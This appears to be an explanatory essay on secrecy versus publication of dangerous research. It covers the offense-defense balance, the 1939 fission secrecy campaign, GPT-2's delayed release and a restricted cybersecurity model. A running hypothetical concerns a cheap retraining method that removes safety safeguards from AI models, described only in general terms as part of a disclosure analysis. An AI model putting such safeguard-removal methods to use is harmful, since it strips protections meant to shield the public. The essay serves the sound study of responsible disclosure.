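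Advisers run into the same problem with governments. Suppose an adviser asks for powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion, and they would last only about five years. An official would reasonably ask what sort of pandemic could justify buying them, and the adviser may consider the full answer too dangerous to give.

A biosecurity grantmaker responded that much of the field's silence has ordinary causes, such as a lack of time to write things up and worries about donors or public relations. Organisations could be much more open about their strategies without revealing anything dangerous.

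Outsiders also struggle to tell a real secret from an empty claim. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen mainly the model's successes. They noted that Anthropic hadn't said how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist, and that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models.

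Anthropic's later figures are a partial answer to the first objection. By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and if Anthropic sent them the most promising ones first, the rate for the rest would be lower.

Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding alone whose software to defend first, a problem that better figures wouldn't solve. They thought the model would probably be weakest on specialised software, such as the programs in medical devices and industrial equipment, unless someone with the right expertise guided it. An attacker might have that expertise when Anthropic's engineers didn't. They believed Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and they didn't ask it to release the model to everyone. They wanted independent audits, overall performance figures and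 funded access for outside researchers.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics, borrowing arguments from software security, said that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile.

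Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether these arguments suit AI. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have got it anyway. It therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would like to use Ruth's method. Twenty could work it out themselves, and publishing her half page would let another 280 use it. If she also released a program that did everything automatically, the number of groups helped might rise from 280 to 780.

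The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, how many people will work on it, whether a good defence exists and how easily that defence can spread. The table applies the main questions to three findings, and the answers are rough judgements.

| Question | Bug in a file reader | Virus with no vaccine or treatment | Ruth's training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often, especially with AI | Very few could | Some well-funded groups could |
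| Could they use a published description? | Easily, if it includes a working attack | Only with laboratory skills | Yes, with programming skills and a few hundred dollars |
| Is there a good defence? | Yes, a patch | No | None known |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Usually, through software updates | There is little to distribute | Not to models people have already downloaded |
| Better choice for security | Publish after the patch | Withhold the details | Withhold the recipe and warn defenders |

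The first column depends on somebody having time to write the patch. Often nobody does, as the backlog in open-source software shows, and a bug that nobody will fix for a year is more like the virus.

Knowledge of an attack doesn't always help people defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge is no use to someone building a bunker. A defence can also cost too much to adopt. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple, completely effective remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which would mean changing locks by hand all over the world.

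Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in software security. Many AI attacks exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are much harder to change than a line of code. But Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security. Ruth's method also makes models better at ordinary work, and a full decision about whether to publish it would have to count that benefit.

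They also asked researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to consider what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise, each researcher could justify publishing by pointing to the others. This advice is less helpful if Ruth knows that a rival's paper will appear on Friday, because her silence will protect very little after that.

### The campaign to keep fission secret

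The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade a whole field to stay silent. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews.

By January 1939, physicists had learned that a neutron, a small uncharged particle, can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep any evidence of this from Nazi Germany. When he raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by not exaggerating a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

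In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing but soon agreed to delay its own papers.

At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that important results could stay secret but went along with the plan.

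Joliot refused to join the agreement. He believed in open science and expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. As far as he knew, only two refugees with little standing were behind the plan. If other laboratories broke the agreement, his team might lose credit and research funding. A news report had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already published the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* instead mentions a letter that one journal had received before all the Americans joined the agreement.

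On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate of the number of neutrons released by each fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard then tried to keep individual papers secret. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons and keep the reaction going. Reactors can produce plutonium, and Ord (2022) lists understanding graphite among the prerequisites for a plutonium bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but agreed after a senior colleague made the same request.

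German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. It's hard to be more definite because the German project also had far fewer people and much less money than the American one.

That June, the physicist Gregory Breit used his position on a national scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission. Other physicists reviewed them, and the committee held back the sensitive ones. Breit promised to publish these eventually, with their original dates and public credit for the authors' restraint. Within a few weeks, his committee controlled publication of American fission research.

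Breit had several advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. Germany was defeating France, so the danger no longer seemed remote. His request came from an official body, and a few journals published nearly all the important American papers. But the lack of publications was itself a clue to other countries. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

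### A research team that shared too little

Secrecy seems to have harmed a small MIRI team that Thomas Kwa joined in September 2022. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) reports that Soares mentored the team but withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they might also help people build more capable AI. The team thought it needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share. Its members were trying to learn his way of thinking, so they would have had to work out which of their own ideas came from his before speaking to anyone else. This discouraged them from sharing anything.

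They had misunderstood at least part of the arrangement. Soares later explained that he had left decisions about sharing to Vivek Hebbar, a member of the team.

The team abandoned one approach after another and produced no impressive results. When its members finally discussed the work with an experienced outsider, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

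Kwa later roughly estimated the risk that the secrecy was meant to reduce. He gave Soares's way of thinking a 15% chance of being useful for building more capable AI. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading to the wider field if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without it. That difference could justify a lot of caution if the harm were great enough, but Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for such strict secrecy. He suggested working openly until a project starts to produce impressive results, then going private. This would fail if the first impressive result was the dangerous one, which he considered unlikely.

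Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, vague goals and difficulty communicating with Soares. A teammate disputed the overall impression he gave.

### What the cases can show

The fission campaign shows that scientists can censor themselves without a government order, and that one important laboratory can make the effort fail. It can't show how often secrecy works, because many successful secrets remain unknown and many failures aren't interesting enough for anyone to record. People remember the graphite measurement because it may have affected a world war.

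The graphite case is also a poor guide to how long Ruth's secret would last. Few laboratories in 1939 had the equipment or the interest to count the neutrons from uranium, whereas many thousands of people can now retrain a small AI model. The graphite result might not have stayed secret for long if the German scientists had measured carbon correctly, and a researcher today can't count on every rival making a mistake. Google's quantum circuits, for example, stayed secret for only about two months.

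Kwa's account shows how secrecy can keep useful criticism from reaching a project. But nobody can know how the year would have gone with fewer restrictions, and Kwa wasn't sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have made the team more successful.

### Where the two sides disagree

People who favour secrecy usually expect others to take longer to find the same result than people who favour openness do. Suppose Daniel's laboratory needs six months to build a defence. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else will discover Ruth's method, the secret has a 74% chance of lasting long enough. If the monthly chance is 20%, the secret's chance of lasting falls to 26%. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, and better AI research tools will probably raise it.

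*My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes a more extreme position. It argues that a secret known to more than one person eventually reaches everyone, so a small group that keeps one is just protecting its own advantage. It concludes that anyone who knows a dangerous secret that others also know should warn their government and then broadcast it. But Ruth would need to keep her secret for only six months if the laboratory could finish its defence by then.

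The two sides also disagree about whether defenders can use the information. Ruth's collaborator makes a good point that the person who could find a defence may be someone neither Ruth nor Daniel has heard of. Ruth could publish the general finding that cheap retraining can remove safeguards, and ask for solutions without giving her recipe. Anyone with a promising idea could then test it privately with Daniel's laboratory. This would probably attract fewer people than full publication, but it would help attackers much less.

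Another disagreement is about how many people must cooperate to keep a finding secret. If everyone in a field has to stay silent, failure is likely because any one person can disclose it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Ruth's group and Daniel's team have a much better chance of protecting one recipe for a few months. They also avoid most of the drawbacks of a field that publishes nothing, though strict security would still slow their own research.

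People who agree that a finding should stay secret may still disagree about who should check that decision. Those who keep the secret can gain status, money or a head start, and they can say that anyone who knew what they knew would agree with them. *Security Classification of Information* warns that governments can lose credibility through unnecessary secrecy, and gives secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests as an example. Breit's committee had a partial safeguard, because physicists from several institutions read the papers and released the harmless ones. If Ruth and Daniel's laboratory withhold her method, they should let a specialist with no stake in it review the decision.

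Part of the dispute is about values. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but found its long-term effects harder to judge. He thought the case for openness might depend on whether the aim is to help people alive now or to give future generations' well-being equal weight. Ruth and her collaborator could therefore agree about every risk and still make different choices because their aims differ.
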